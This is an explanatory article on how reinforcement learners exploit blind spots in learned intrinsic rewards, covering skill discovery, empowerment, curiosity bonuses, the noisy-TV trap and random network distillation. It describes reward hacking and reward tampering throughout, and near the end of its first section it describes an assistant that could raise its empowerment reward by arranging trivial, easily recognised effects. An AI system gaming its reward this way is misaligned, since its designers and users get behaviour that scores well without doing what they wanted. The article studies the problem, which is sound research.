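# How reinforcement learners exploit blind spots in learned intrinsic rewards

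## Learned intrinsic rewards and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score, called the reward. In the standard setting, which Yuan (2022) describes in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in every state s. Training adjusts the policy, now usually a neural network, to increase the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

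Often the task itself supplies the reward, for example points in a video game. Many tasks pay so rarely that an agent acting at random almost never earns anything, and then it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the learning system computes for itself from what it observes, such as a bonus for surprise. In the usual formula, found for instance in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), the total reward at each step is

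r = r_task + β·r_intrinsic

where β sets the weight of the bonus. Most researchers fix β in advance and tune it by hand, although its value can strongly affect learning, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some systems drop the task reward and learn from the intrinsic reward alone.

A bonus changes the problem that the agent is solving. One form of bonus, γφ(s′) − φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′, leaves the best policy unchanged. Here φ is any function of the state, and γ is the return's per-step discount factor. Yuan points out that intrinsic rewards need not have this form, so they may change which policy is best. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a bonus that never fades may keep the trained policy from reaching the task's optimum.

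Some intrinsic rewards come from a fixed formula, such as a bonus of 1/√N for a state the agent has visited N times. Others come from a second neural network, the reward model, which learns alongside the policy. This network can be wrong, and a policy trained to maximise its output will tend to learn behaviour that the model rewards too highly.

### The training loop

Skill discovery is a simple example of a learned intrinsic reward. In *Diversity Is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots with no task reward. At the start of each episode, the program draws a code z at random from a fixed set, and the policy receives z along with the state until the episode ends. The policy's behaviour for a given z is called a skill. A second network, the discriminator, takes each state the robot reaches and outputs a probability q(z|s) for every code. The reward is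 high when the discriminator assigns a high probability to the code the policy was given. Both networks then update, with the policy shifting towards states that make its code easier to identify and the discriminator learning to identify codes better from the states just visited. The next episode therefore starts with a changed policy and a changed reward.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, gave systems of this kind a name and a common description. The agent's observations depend on a label y. A discriminator estimates the probability of y from the agent's trajectory (its sequence of states and actions), and a fixed formula turns that probability into reward. In skill discovery, y is the code. In another of their tasks, y is the digit in a cluttered picture, and the policy moves a small window around to find it. In a third, y is the number of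 objects on a table, and a humanoid robot walks round the table to see hidden ones. Li and colleagues also include curiosity bonuses and the training of language models on a learned model of human preferences in this class. However, their analysis covers only reward models that classify, and most curiosity bonuses come from networks that predict.

The policy learns from a reward model that is itself trained on data the policy collects. Li and colleagues worried mainly that this loop makes learning unstable, because an immature reward model produces noisy rewards and an immature policy produces uninformative observations, which leaves neither network much to learn from. The loop also means that the reward model has trained only on situations that past policies reached, which matters more for exploits. Whenever the policy changes its behaviour, it moves towards situations where the reward model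 has had less training, and the reward there depends on how the model happens to generalise.

### Mutual information and empowerment

Several of these rewards are estimates of mutual information, a quantity from information theory. It rests on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely codes has three. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define the mutual information of two variables as the drop in entropy of one when the other becomes known:

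I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, and H(Z|S) is the entropy that remains once S is known. If each of eight skills takes a robot to a different corner of a building, the robot's final position identifies the code and the mutual information is three bits. If all eight skills lead to the same places equally often, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is symmetric in Z and S. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

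Empowerment applies the same measure to actions and their results. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), defined it as the capacity of an agent's actuation channel: the most information that the agent could send into its own future observations by choosing what to do. In symbols,

E(s) = max I(A;S′|s)

where A is the action, S′ the state that follows, and the maximum runs over every way of distributing probability among the actions available in s. When actions have certain results, Salge and colleagues show, this comes down to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach. Take a grid in which an agent can step in four directions or stand still, and in which a step into a wall leaves it where it was. In an open cell it has five possible next positions and an empowerment of 2.32 bits. In a corner it has three, or 1.58 bits. Walled in on all sides it has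 one, and zero bits.

In practice researchers look several steps ahead. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, use sequences of K actions and the state at the end. They call the part of the agent that computes intrinsic reward the critic, a convenient word for a reward model that estimates empowerment. The longer horizon can matter a great deal, as a toy environment in Belikov (2026), *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, shows. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. It sees 0 until it has acted twice, and then sees 1 only if its two actions differed. If it picks both actions at random, neither action alone carries any information about what follows it, but together they determine the outcome and so carry one bit of information about it.

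Empowerment measures what an agent could do. Both Salge and colleagues and Mohamed and Rezende stress that the action distribution that attains the maximum is generally not the one the agent follows. The same holds when the agent is a person assisted by a machine. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a person's empowerment given a robot's policy, using a formula that does not include the person's goals. The paper uses the maximising distribution to score the state, not to predict the person's behaviour.

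Empowerment is a property of the state and the environment, so no policy can raise it directly. A policy can choose actions that use more of the capacity in a given state, and can reach states where the capacity is high. Belikov uses the term "on-policy empowerment" for the mutual information under the policy in use, which never exceeds E(s).

### The variational lower bound

To compute I(Z;S) exactly one needs p(z|s), the true probability of each code given the state. Nobody has it except in very small environments, because it depends on everything the policy and the environment might do. The standard substitute is a bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003, and it takes only a few lines to derive. By definition,

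I(Z;S) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

where E denotes the average over pairs of codes and states. Adding and subtracting log q(z|s), the output of a learned discriminator, gives

I(Z;S) = E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)] + E[log p(z|s) − log q(z|s)]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution p(z|s) to the learned one q(z|s), averaged over states. KL divergence measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Dropping it leaves

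I(Z;S) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) writes the bound with this gap included. The expression in the square brackets is the reward that Eysenbach and colleagues gave their robots. Replacing the codes with actions gives log q(a|s,s′) − log π(a|s), a lower bound on on-policy empowerment and therefore on empowerment itself. Training the discriminator as usual, to assign high probability to the right answer, shrinks the gap.

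A small example illustrates the bound. Suppose two equally likely codes lead to some state s equally often, so that s carries no information about the code, but the discriminator gives code 1 a probability of 0.9 there. An episode under code 1 then receives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, each time it passes through s, while an episode under code 2 receives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average is −0.74 bits against a true value of zero, and the shortfall of 0.74 bits is the KL divergence. A bad discriminator can give one code too much reward in one state, but the average reward over everything the policy does cannot exceed the true value.

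The average must be taken over data from the current policy. Pairs stored from an earlier policy can mix codes and states in different proportions. If most of the stored visits to s came from code 1, their average reward would be well above what s is worth under the current policy. A small batch can mislead in the same way by chance. A tight bound also does not guarantee that the discriminator is accurate everywhere. The proof in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) shows that the gap closes when q equals p almost everywhere under the sampled distribution, so q can take any value in states that the policy never visits.

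Some popular estimators lack even the average guarantee. Poole and colleagues show that estimates from one of them, MINE, are neither upper nor lower bounds on mutual information. According to *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), if a lower bound must hold with high confidence and assume nothing about the underlying distribution, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the size of the bound. Certifying 20 nats would take on the order of e²⁰ samples, about half a billion. Skill discovery partly avoids this problem because the program draws the codes itself, so their entropy is known exactly. But a critic that estimates a person's empowerment from the person's own behaviour must also learn how the person distributes actions.

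Li and colleagues also concluded that the reward is too low, but by a different argument. They compared a discriminator in training with one from a finished run, and found that its errors in probability averaged close to zero except at the start. The logarithm turns such errors into a reward that is too low on average, by roughly E[δ²]/(2p²), where δ is the error and p the true probability. The bias is worst when p is small, as it is early in training when there are many codes to tell apart. They replaced the logarithmic reward with max(q − p(y), 0), where q is the discriminator's probability for the label and p(y) is the label's prior probability. With 128 skills in a four-room environment, this did far better than the logarithmic reward and about as well as a more elaborate method that trains an ensemble of discriminators.

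### Blind spots and exploits

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent's discovery of "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". A blind spot in a learned reward is a set of situations in which the reward model's score departs from what its designers wanted it to measure. An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward from a blind spot. The term does not imply that the agent intends to exploit anything, since ordinary training produces exploits by strengthening whatever behaviour the reward model scored highly.

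Li and colleagues use the phrase "reward hacking" for an experiment that involves no exploit. They replaced the discriminator that learns alongside the policy with a pretrained, frozen one, as a stand-in for an oracle that knows the true probabilities. On the digit task, this made training faster and the final accuracy higher, so the difference between the runs measures how much an immature discriminator slows training and lowers accuracy. Their finding that errors average out near zero is also weak evidence against exploits, because they averaged over random test samples, whereas a policy in training moves towards the particular errors that raise its reward.

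Blind spots in a learned intrinsic reward come from estimator faults or objective faults. In an estimator fault, the network measures its quantity badly, and the behaviour would not be rewarded if the reward model were perfect. More data, a larger network or a better training method could remove the exploit. In an objective fault, the quantity itself is high in situations that the designers did not want. The behaviour would still be rewarded if the reward model were perfect, and a more accurate network would reward those situations more reliably.

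Curiosity rewards can have either fault. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity*, reviews his 1990 design, in which an agent earns reward wherever its predictor makes large errors. He warns that such an agent may fix on parts of the environment where the errors stay high "due to randomness, or due to computational limitations" of the predictor. If the predictor's limitations are the cause, this is an estimator fault, because a perfect predictor would end the attraction. The noisy TV is an objective fault, caused by randomness. Even the best possible predictor cannot foresee the next frame of static on a television screen, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can go on collecting reward in front of it.

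Whether the noisy TV counts as an estimator fault or an objective fault depends on what we take the reward model to measure. The test is useful only if "perfect" refers to the quantity in the reward formula, which here is prediction error. If it referred to what the designers wanted the agent to find, such as things it could learn, the noisy TV would be an estimator fault, because prediction error is a poor estimate of that. But then every objective fault would count as an estimator fault, because every reward is a poor estimate of something its designers wanted.

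Empowerment has objective faults too. Belikov argues that an agent maximising it can stay beside a switch with many settings, because the switch offers many distinct results that the agent controls. The critic's estimate is correct in this case. Belikov thinks the problem probably can't be solved on the agent's side and suggests changing the environment, for instance by giving the agent a store of energy that runs down, so that it has to leave the switch to recharge. With continuous actions, empowerment can be infinite if the environment has no noise and the agent can recover its actions from their results to arbitrary precision, because there is then no limit to the information an action can carry. Mohamed and Rezende found a related problem in the optimisation, where variances could diverge, and they limited the entropy of the actions.

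*AI Finds A Way* makes a similar distinction, between flawed reward signals and environments with bugs or missing constraints, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. Estimator faults and objective faults would both count as flawed signals under that distinction. Reward tampering is even closer to the noisy TV. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies agents that have an action for tampering with their reward. It compares that action to a television whose channel the agent can change, because both are sources of intrinsic reward that the agent controls and that do not help with the task.

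### Opposed and cooperating reward models

Reward models also differ in whether the policy's success helps or hurts their own training objective. In Schmidhuber's curious agent, the predictor is trained to reduce its errors, while the policy earns reward by increasing them. Schmidhuber points out that generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, have the same structure. Adversarial imitation applies this structure to behaviour. A discriminator is trained to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as the expert's.

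In skill discovery, the two networks are trained to increase the same quantity. Eysenbach and colleagues call their method "a cooperative game" and credit this with avoiding many of the instabilities of adversarial training. Poole and colleagues make the same observation about maximising a lower bound on mutual information in general, where all the parameters serve one objective, unlike in an adversarial network. Empowerment is also cooperative, since both the policy and the critic do better when the critic can infer the actions from their results.

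Opposition between the policy and the reward model helps correct exploits. When the policy finds a situation that the reward model handles badly, it produces many examples of that situation, and training on them lowers the reward. The exploit lasts only as long as the reward model fails to learn, which is why noise is such a persistent problem for curiosity. A reward model that cooperates with the policy doesn't correct exploits in this way. In the earlier example, both codes reached state s equally often, but the discriminator wrongly favoured code 1 there. Code 1 earns 0.85 bits in s and code 2 loses 2.32, so the policy learns to pass through s under code 1 and avoid it under code 2. This makes the discriminator's prediction correct, because s now does identify code 1. Further training makes the discriminator more confident, and the reward climbs towards the full one bit.

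By then the estimator has no remaining error. The discriminator identifies the code correctly, and the mutual information is at its maximum, since the reward cannot exceed log N with N equally likely codes. The reward does not depend on whether the two skills differ in any way that a person would care about, so skills that barely differ can receive the full reward.

The two distinctions are independent of each other, and each combination has its own typical behaviour:

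| | Estimator fault | Objective fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Opposed** | A curious agent stays where events follow a rule too complex for its predictor | A curious agent stays in front of random noise |
| **Cooperating** | A skill learner keeps to familiar states, because its discriminator underpays new ones | An agent maximising empowerment stays beside a switch with many settings |

An assistant trained to raise a person's estimated empowerment would fall in the lower row. Its critic learns to infer the person's actions from what happens next, and the assistant gets more reward when those inferences are correct. It can increase its reward by giving the person more real control, or by arranging the surroundings so that trivial actions have easily recognizable effects.

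## Curious agents held by noise

The most common curiosity bonus is the prediction error of a network that learns from the agent's experience what follows each action. Normally the bonus in a place fades as the agent gathers experience there, so the agent has to look elsewhere for reward. Where the outcome of an action is random, more experience does not lower the error, so the bonus never fades.

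### The prediction-error bonus

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the bonus as

r = −log p(φ(x′)|x,a)

Here x is what the agent observes, usually the last few frames of a video game, a is the action it takes, and x′ is the next observation. The function φ turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers called features. The predictor assigns probabilities to the possible next features, and p is the probability it assigned to the features of x′. An outcome with probability 1 gives no reward, and an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand gives a reward of 6.9 nats.

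Most systems use a simpler form of the bonus, the squared error ‖f(x,a) − φ(x′)‖², where f(x,a) is a single guess at the next features φ(x′). The two forms are the same, up to a constant and a scale factor, if the predictor's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around the guess.

To see what a perfect predictor would pay, take the average bonus over everything that might follow action a in situation x. If p* stands for the true probabilities, then

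E[r] = H(φ(X′)|x,a) + KL(p*‖p)

The first term is the entropy of the transition, a property of the environment that training cannot change. The second is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the predictor's, which training shrinks towards zero. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that with infinite experience the bonus converges to the entropy, not to zero. Once the predictor has learned all it can, the policy that spends its time on the most random transitions earns the most intrinsic reward.

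Suppose an agent can walk down a corridor, where each step brings one fixed view, or press a button that makes a screen show one of 32 equally likely images. In both places, the untrained predictor gives each of 32 candidate views a probability of 1/32, so the intrinsic reward starts at ln 32, or about 3.47 nats a step. In the corridor, the reward falls to 0.69 nats when the predictor has learned to give the correct view a probability of 0.5, to 0.01 nats at a probability of 0.99, and soon to practically nothing. At the screen, 1/32 was the right probability from the beginning, so the millionth press still gives a reward of 3.47 nats, although the agent has seen every image thousands of times and only their order is unpredictable.

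A small bonus that never ends can outweigh a task reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, pressing the button forever is worth 3.47/(1 − 0.99), or 347 nats. In a side experiment on five Atari games, Burda and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01. At that weight, pressing the button forever is worth 3.47 units of reward, while a task that gives 1 unit on completion is worth at most 1. A low enough weight would make the task worth more, but it would also weaken the bonus in unexplored corridors, where the agent needs it.

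The squared-error form has the same problem. The best single guess at a random outcome is the average of the possible outcomes, and the error that remains is their variance. If a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best guess is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. Summed over an 84-by-84 frame of such static, the reward is 1,764 every time. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) derives the corresponding remainder for unsquared error and calls it the "irreducible noise floor".

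Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, measured this effect without an agent. They trained a network to predict the second image in a pair of handwritten digits from the first. Each 0 was paired with an identical image, and each 1 with a random digit from 2 to 9. When trained with squared error, the network learned to predict the identical images, but its errors on the random pairs stayed much larger. A curious agent that could choose between the two kinds of pair would have earned more reward from the random ones.

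The problem has been known for almost as long as the bonus has existed. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) noted that in a non-deterministic environment, the agent from his 1990 design will focus on parts that are "inherently unpredictable". He proposed rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictor instead. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) uses a later example, an agent in front of a television showing white noise, which it takes from a 2010 paper by Schmidhuber.

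### Features that leave out what the agent cannot affect

Pathak and colleagues tried to keep prediction error as the reward and remove the noise from what the predictor has to predict. Their own example is an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. The position of each leaf in the next frame is very hard to predict, so an agent paid for errors in individual pixels can go on earning reward by looking at a tree. They divide whatever changes an agent's observations into three groups:

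1. things the agent controls;
2. things it does not control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver;
3. things that it does not control and that do not affect it, such as the leaves.

Good features, they argue, should represent the first two groups and leave out the third.

They obtained such features by training a network on a different task. An encoder computes φ(x) and φ(x′) from two successive observations, and a second network predicts from these features which action the agent took in between. This is called an inverse dynamics model because it infers an action from its result. The two networks are trained together. The leaves' positions don't help identify the action, so nothing in this training pushes the encoder to record them. A separate predictor then guesses φ(x′) from φ(x) and the action, and its squared error is the bonus.

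The method does not quite match the three groups because its training favours whatever reveals the agent's action, which covers the first group but may miss much of the second. Burda and colleagues list this as a possible weakness, since the features may omit important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect.

Pathak and colleagues first tested the method against noise in VizDoom, a three-dimensional shooting game. The agent earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest 270 steps from the start in a map of nine rooms, and white noise replaced 40% of every image. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still succeeded most of the time. An agent whose predictor worked on raw pixels struggled, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

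The test used only a fixed patch of static, which looks equally random in every room and so can't draw an agent to any particular place. It did not include noise that an agent could seek out or switch on. The static probably harms the pixel-based agent by swamping the difference in bonus between familiar and unfamiliar rooms. A bonus of pure noise gives no guidance, and when Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, none of the agents reached the vest.

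### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues, whose team included Pathak, built that case in a maze of nine rooms made with the Unity game engine. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before that. Without a curiosity bonus, it didn't find the goal in any trial. With the bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. This held for both inverse-dynamics features and random features, which come from a network whose weights stay at their random starting values.

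The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, but in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that the agent could leave the television only when its surroundings seemed more interesting than what came next on the screen. This fits the formula for the bonus, because a room can earn a larger bonus than the entropy of a channel change until the predictor learns it. An agent that finds enough such rooms may reach the goal before their bonuses fade, and from then on the task reward also draws it away from the screen.

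The experiment shows that the trap can occur in a working system and need not be permanent, but it gives little evidence of how severe the trap would be elsewhere. The researchers chose the television's images and gave the agent a separate action for changing them. Duller images or a larger reward at the goal might have produced a different learning curve. They also averaged the reported reward from the maze over a small number of runs, so the result is best read as a demonstration.

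### Why the remote control defeats the features

The television was irrelevant to reaching the goal, but the agent controlled it. A change of channel is good evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so the inverse dynamics model identifies actions better if its features record what is on the screen, even though those features are supposed to exclude irrelevant noise.

If the encoder sorts the screen's 32 images into k equally large groups and records only the group, the inverse model can detect a press when the new image falls into a different group from the old one, which happens with probability (k − 1)/k. It detects half of the presses with two groups and 31 out of 32 with a separate group for each image. Training therefore pushes the encoder to tell all the images apart. The predictor's input includes the button press but doesn't indicate which image will follow, so the bonus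 for each press is at least ln k. As the number of groups grows from two to 32, the inverse model detects more presses and this minimum bonus rises from 0.69 to 3.47 nats.

Later experiments showed the same weakness in other environments. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and trained agents on the intrinsic reward alone. Agents using inverse-dynamics features did better than those using raw pixels when this action was unavailable, but both kinds got stuck on the noise action once it was added. In a simpler grid of four or six rooms, the researchers scrambled about half of the agent's view whenever it chose an action that had no other effect. An agent rewarded for squared prediction error then visited far fewer places than without the noise.

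Jarrett and colleagues compared how several kinds of noise affected BYOL-Explore in one small maze. This 2022 curiosity algorithm predicts its own learned encoding of future observations, and it had achieved superhuman results on Atari games that are hard to explore. Without noise, the agent reached all four of the markers used to measure its progress. When doing nothing produced a layer of random pixels, the agent immediately got stuck choosing to do nothing.

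Noise hindered the agent even when the agent could not control it. In another version of the maze, blocks moved back and forth at random whatever the agent did, and it hardly got beyond the first two markers. It could still stay where it saw the blocks. In a third version, random pixels covered a quarter of all frames, wherever the agent was and whatever it did, and it again made little progress. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the size of the noise, which exceeded that of everything else happening in the maze.

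### Two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

In all of these experiments, the researchers added the noise to test for the trap. The trap has also appeared in video games where nobody was trying to produce it.

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player climbs and jumps through 24 rooms on the first level, collecting keys and avoiding enemies. Points are rare, which made the game a standard test for exploration. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, researchers often run it with sticky actions, meaning that the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In a blog post about its exploration research, OpenAI says its researchers expected a bonus for prediction error to lead the agent to discover rooms and interact with objects in this largely deterministic game.

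*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, by Burda, Edwards and colleagues, explains why an agent went back and forth between two rooms. When the agent is close to the boundary, one more step may take it across, or a repeated action may keep it where it is. The model cannot predict which will happen, so its error there never goes away.

Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game, but the squared-error form of the bonus helps explain why the agent settled at a boundary between rooms. Suppose the emulator repeats the old action 10% of the time, and this leads to a different next frame. The average squared error of the best possible guess is 0.1 × 0.9 × D², where D is the distance between the features of the two possible frames. In the middle of a room, a repeated action shifts one small figure by a few pixels, so D is small. At the boundary, it determines which room fills the screen.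 If D is ten times as large there, the bonus is a hundred times as large. With the logarithmic form and accurate probabilities, the average bonus would be 0.33 nats in both places.

The study compared three agents on six games. The first had no bonus, the second received a bonus for errors in predicting the next frame's features, and the third received a bonus from random network distillation, which does not depend on predicting what happens next. The table gives their final average scores.

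| Game | No bonus | Next-frame prediction error | Random network distillation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents with the prediction-error bonus did worse than agents with no bonus. They also received the game's own points as reward, but this was not enough to draw them away from the noise. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!, although it can't be seen in the Pitfall! scores because no agent scored there. Prediction error can still help in a game with sticky actions, as in Venture, where the agent scored 1,712 points with the bonus and none without it.

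Jarrett and colleagues ran the same curiosity algorithm, BYOL-Explore, on Montezuma's Revenge with and without sticky actions. This tests the effect of noise more cleanly than the scores alone, because random network distillation and next-frame prediction differ in more than their resistance to noise. BYOL-Explore discovered many of the rooms without sticky actions, but with them and with curiosity as its only reward, it stopped making progress almost immediately. Adding the game's points helped only slightly. The experiment used three runs per condition and a different kind of predictor from the earlier study, so the result is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one system.

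### Dynamite in Bank Heist

Bank Heist contains a trap even without sticky actions. The player drives a car through four mazes, robs banks and avoids the police. The car can leave a maze through the side of the screen, and each time it enters or exits, the banks move to random positions. The car can also drop dynamite, which explodes after a delay.

In recordings of an earlier curiosity agent, Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed that the agent kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. It used inverse-dynamics features, and curiosity was its only reward. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode, so both kept producing reward. The agent caused both events itself, as it did the channel changes on the television, so features designed to capture the effects of its actions will tend to include them.

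Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained such agents and counted how many pixels of the maze the car covered in an average episode. The agents explored at first and then fell into the trap. Most of the other exploration methods in the comparison were relatively unaffected, but they did not explore particularly well either. Jarrett and colleagues found that BYOL-Explore fell into the same trap. They measured the game score instead of the area covered, and the agent's progress broke down immediately, whether or not it also received the game's points as a reward.

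The source of the recordings matters for judging how common such traps are. Mavor-Parker and colleagues credit them to Pathak and colleagues, but that study covered only VizDoom and Super Mario Bros. The recordings more probably come from the large 2018 study by Burda and colleagues, which trained agents with inverse-dynamics features on 48 Atari games and published videos of them. Burda and colleagues wrote that they "did not observe this effect" in their game experiments and had therefore built the maze with the television. If the recordings are theirs, at least one of their games contained a trap they had overlooked.

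### How well curiosity works without a trap

The large study also provides the best evidence in favor of curiosity rewards. Burda and colleagues trained their agents without points or any signal that a game had ended, and used the game score only to evaluate them afterwards. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. An appendix gives figures of 71% and 67% for most of the training period. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent trained at large scale discovered 11 levels.

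The researchers suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers make them to keep showing players something new. In Breakout, each hit on the wall of bricks leaves a more complicated pattern, while losing the last life restores the original wall, which is familiar and so produces little prediction error. An agent that avoids the original wall therefore also keeps the ball in play and collects points.

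Attraction to unpredictable events was sometimes useful. In Bowling, a curious agent did better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. OpenAI attributes this to the scoreboard, which flashes unpredictably after a strike. If that explanation is right, the Bowling agent responded to the same kind of reward as the agent in front of the television, but played well because the flashing followed good play.

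These results show that noise does not trap curious agents in every environment, but they are weaker evidence that such traps are rare. Random play is easy to beat in most games, and an agent can do so while spending much of its time on noise. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than the random one. Burda and colleagues attribute such failures to inefficient exploration or to a score that has little to do with exploring. Scores alone cannot show whether traps were also involved, and the Bank Heist trap was discovered only when someone watched the agent play.

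Atari games are also unusually predictable, because the emulator is deterministic without sticky actions. Mavor-Parker and colleagues expect more traps in the physical world, where a curious warehouse robot might spend its time watching another robot whose goal it does not understand.

### An objective fault that resembles an estimator fault

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a predictor makes errors: it has seen too few similar examples; the outcome is random; the predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task; or training has failed to find the best version of it. The error is a useful guide to unexplored places only when it comes from a lack of examples.

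The television in the maze is a fault in the objective, like the noisy TV of the thought experiment. So is the boundary between the two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, where the emulator repeats actions at random and no amount of experience would let the agent predict when.

Bank Heist is less clear-cut. In a deterministic emulator, the console's memory determines the banks' new positions. A predictor with access to that memory could presumably predict them, but the agent and its predictor receive only a few recent frames. The bonus measures surprise given the observation x, so a perfect predictor must mean the best one that uses only x. On that reading, the trap is a fault in the objective, and more training would not remove it, although giving the predictor more information might.

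An observer usually can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent's predictor is poor or its environment is truly random, because both lead to exactly the same problem, as Burda and colleagues warn. Bhaskara and Wang similarly point out that a real network's noise floor also includes any error the network can never remove. One test would be to train a larger predictor on the same situation. If the bonus falls, the original predictor was at least partly at fault.

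When the fault is in the objective, a better predictor can even strengthen the trap. Before training, the corridor and the screen each gave a reward of 3.47 nats. When the predictor gives the correct corridor view a probability of 0.99, the screen's reward is about 345 times the corridor's, and the ratio keeps rising as the predictor improves.

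## Bonuses built to ignore noise, and the noise that still fooled them

A curious agent would leave the noisy TV if its bonus covered only epistemic error, which shrinks with experience, and left out aleatoric error, which comes from randomness. But the agent observes only the total. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) divides a predictor's average squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the spread of the outcomes themselves. Variance is how much predictions would differ if the network had learned from other samples of experience. Bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over such samples, for example because the network is too simple. More experience reduces the variance, so a curious agent should look for places where it is high.

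Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error, which correspond roughly to variance, noise and bias. Too few examples cause variance, and random outcomes cause noise. Bias comes from a predictor unsuited to the task or from training that fails to find the best predictor.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues kept prediction error as the bonus but gave the predictor a task with no randomness in it. Their method, random network distillation, has four steps:

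1. Create a network with random weights, the target, and never train it. It turns an observation x into a list of numbers f(x).
2. Create a second network, the predictor, which outputs its own list f̂(x).
3. When the agent reaches an observation x′, pay it ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖².
4. Train the predictor to match the target on the observations the agent has collected.

The target's output is arbitrary, but it is always the same for the same observation. After a coin flip, the agent's bonus depends on how unfamiliar the picture of the coin is, not on whether the predictor could have foreseen heads. After enough flips, both pictures are familiar and the bonus is gone. The same would happen with a screen that shows one of 32 images.

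This design removes random outcomes as a source of error. It also removes error from a predictor that can't represent the target, because a predictor with the same architecture can match the target exactly. Training may still fail to find that match. In its 2018 blog post, OpenAI omits this possibility from its list of error sources and says the design makes the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

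A very good training method could cause the opposite problem. If the predictor learned to match the target even on observations it had never seen, unexplored places would earn no bonus. Burda and colleagues checked this by training the predictor on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as it trained on more examples of it, so ordinary training did not generalise too far.

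In Montezuma's Revenge, agents rewarded with this bonus but not with game points consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21.

### Dancing with skulls

The agent also developed a behavior that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once it has collected all the points it can reliably get, it often keeps returning to dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it repeatedly jumps over the same rolling skull, moves between laser beams, and steps onto bridges that vanish. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. This explanation fits their record of the bonus during one episode, in which eight of the numbered peaks came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy and four when it lost a life.

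If they are right, the dance is not an exploit, because the bonus is supposed to measure unfamiliarity and a picture of the player in mid-air above a skull is unfamiliar. The score is accurate, even if the designers may have hoped the agent would earn it by finding new rooms.

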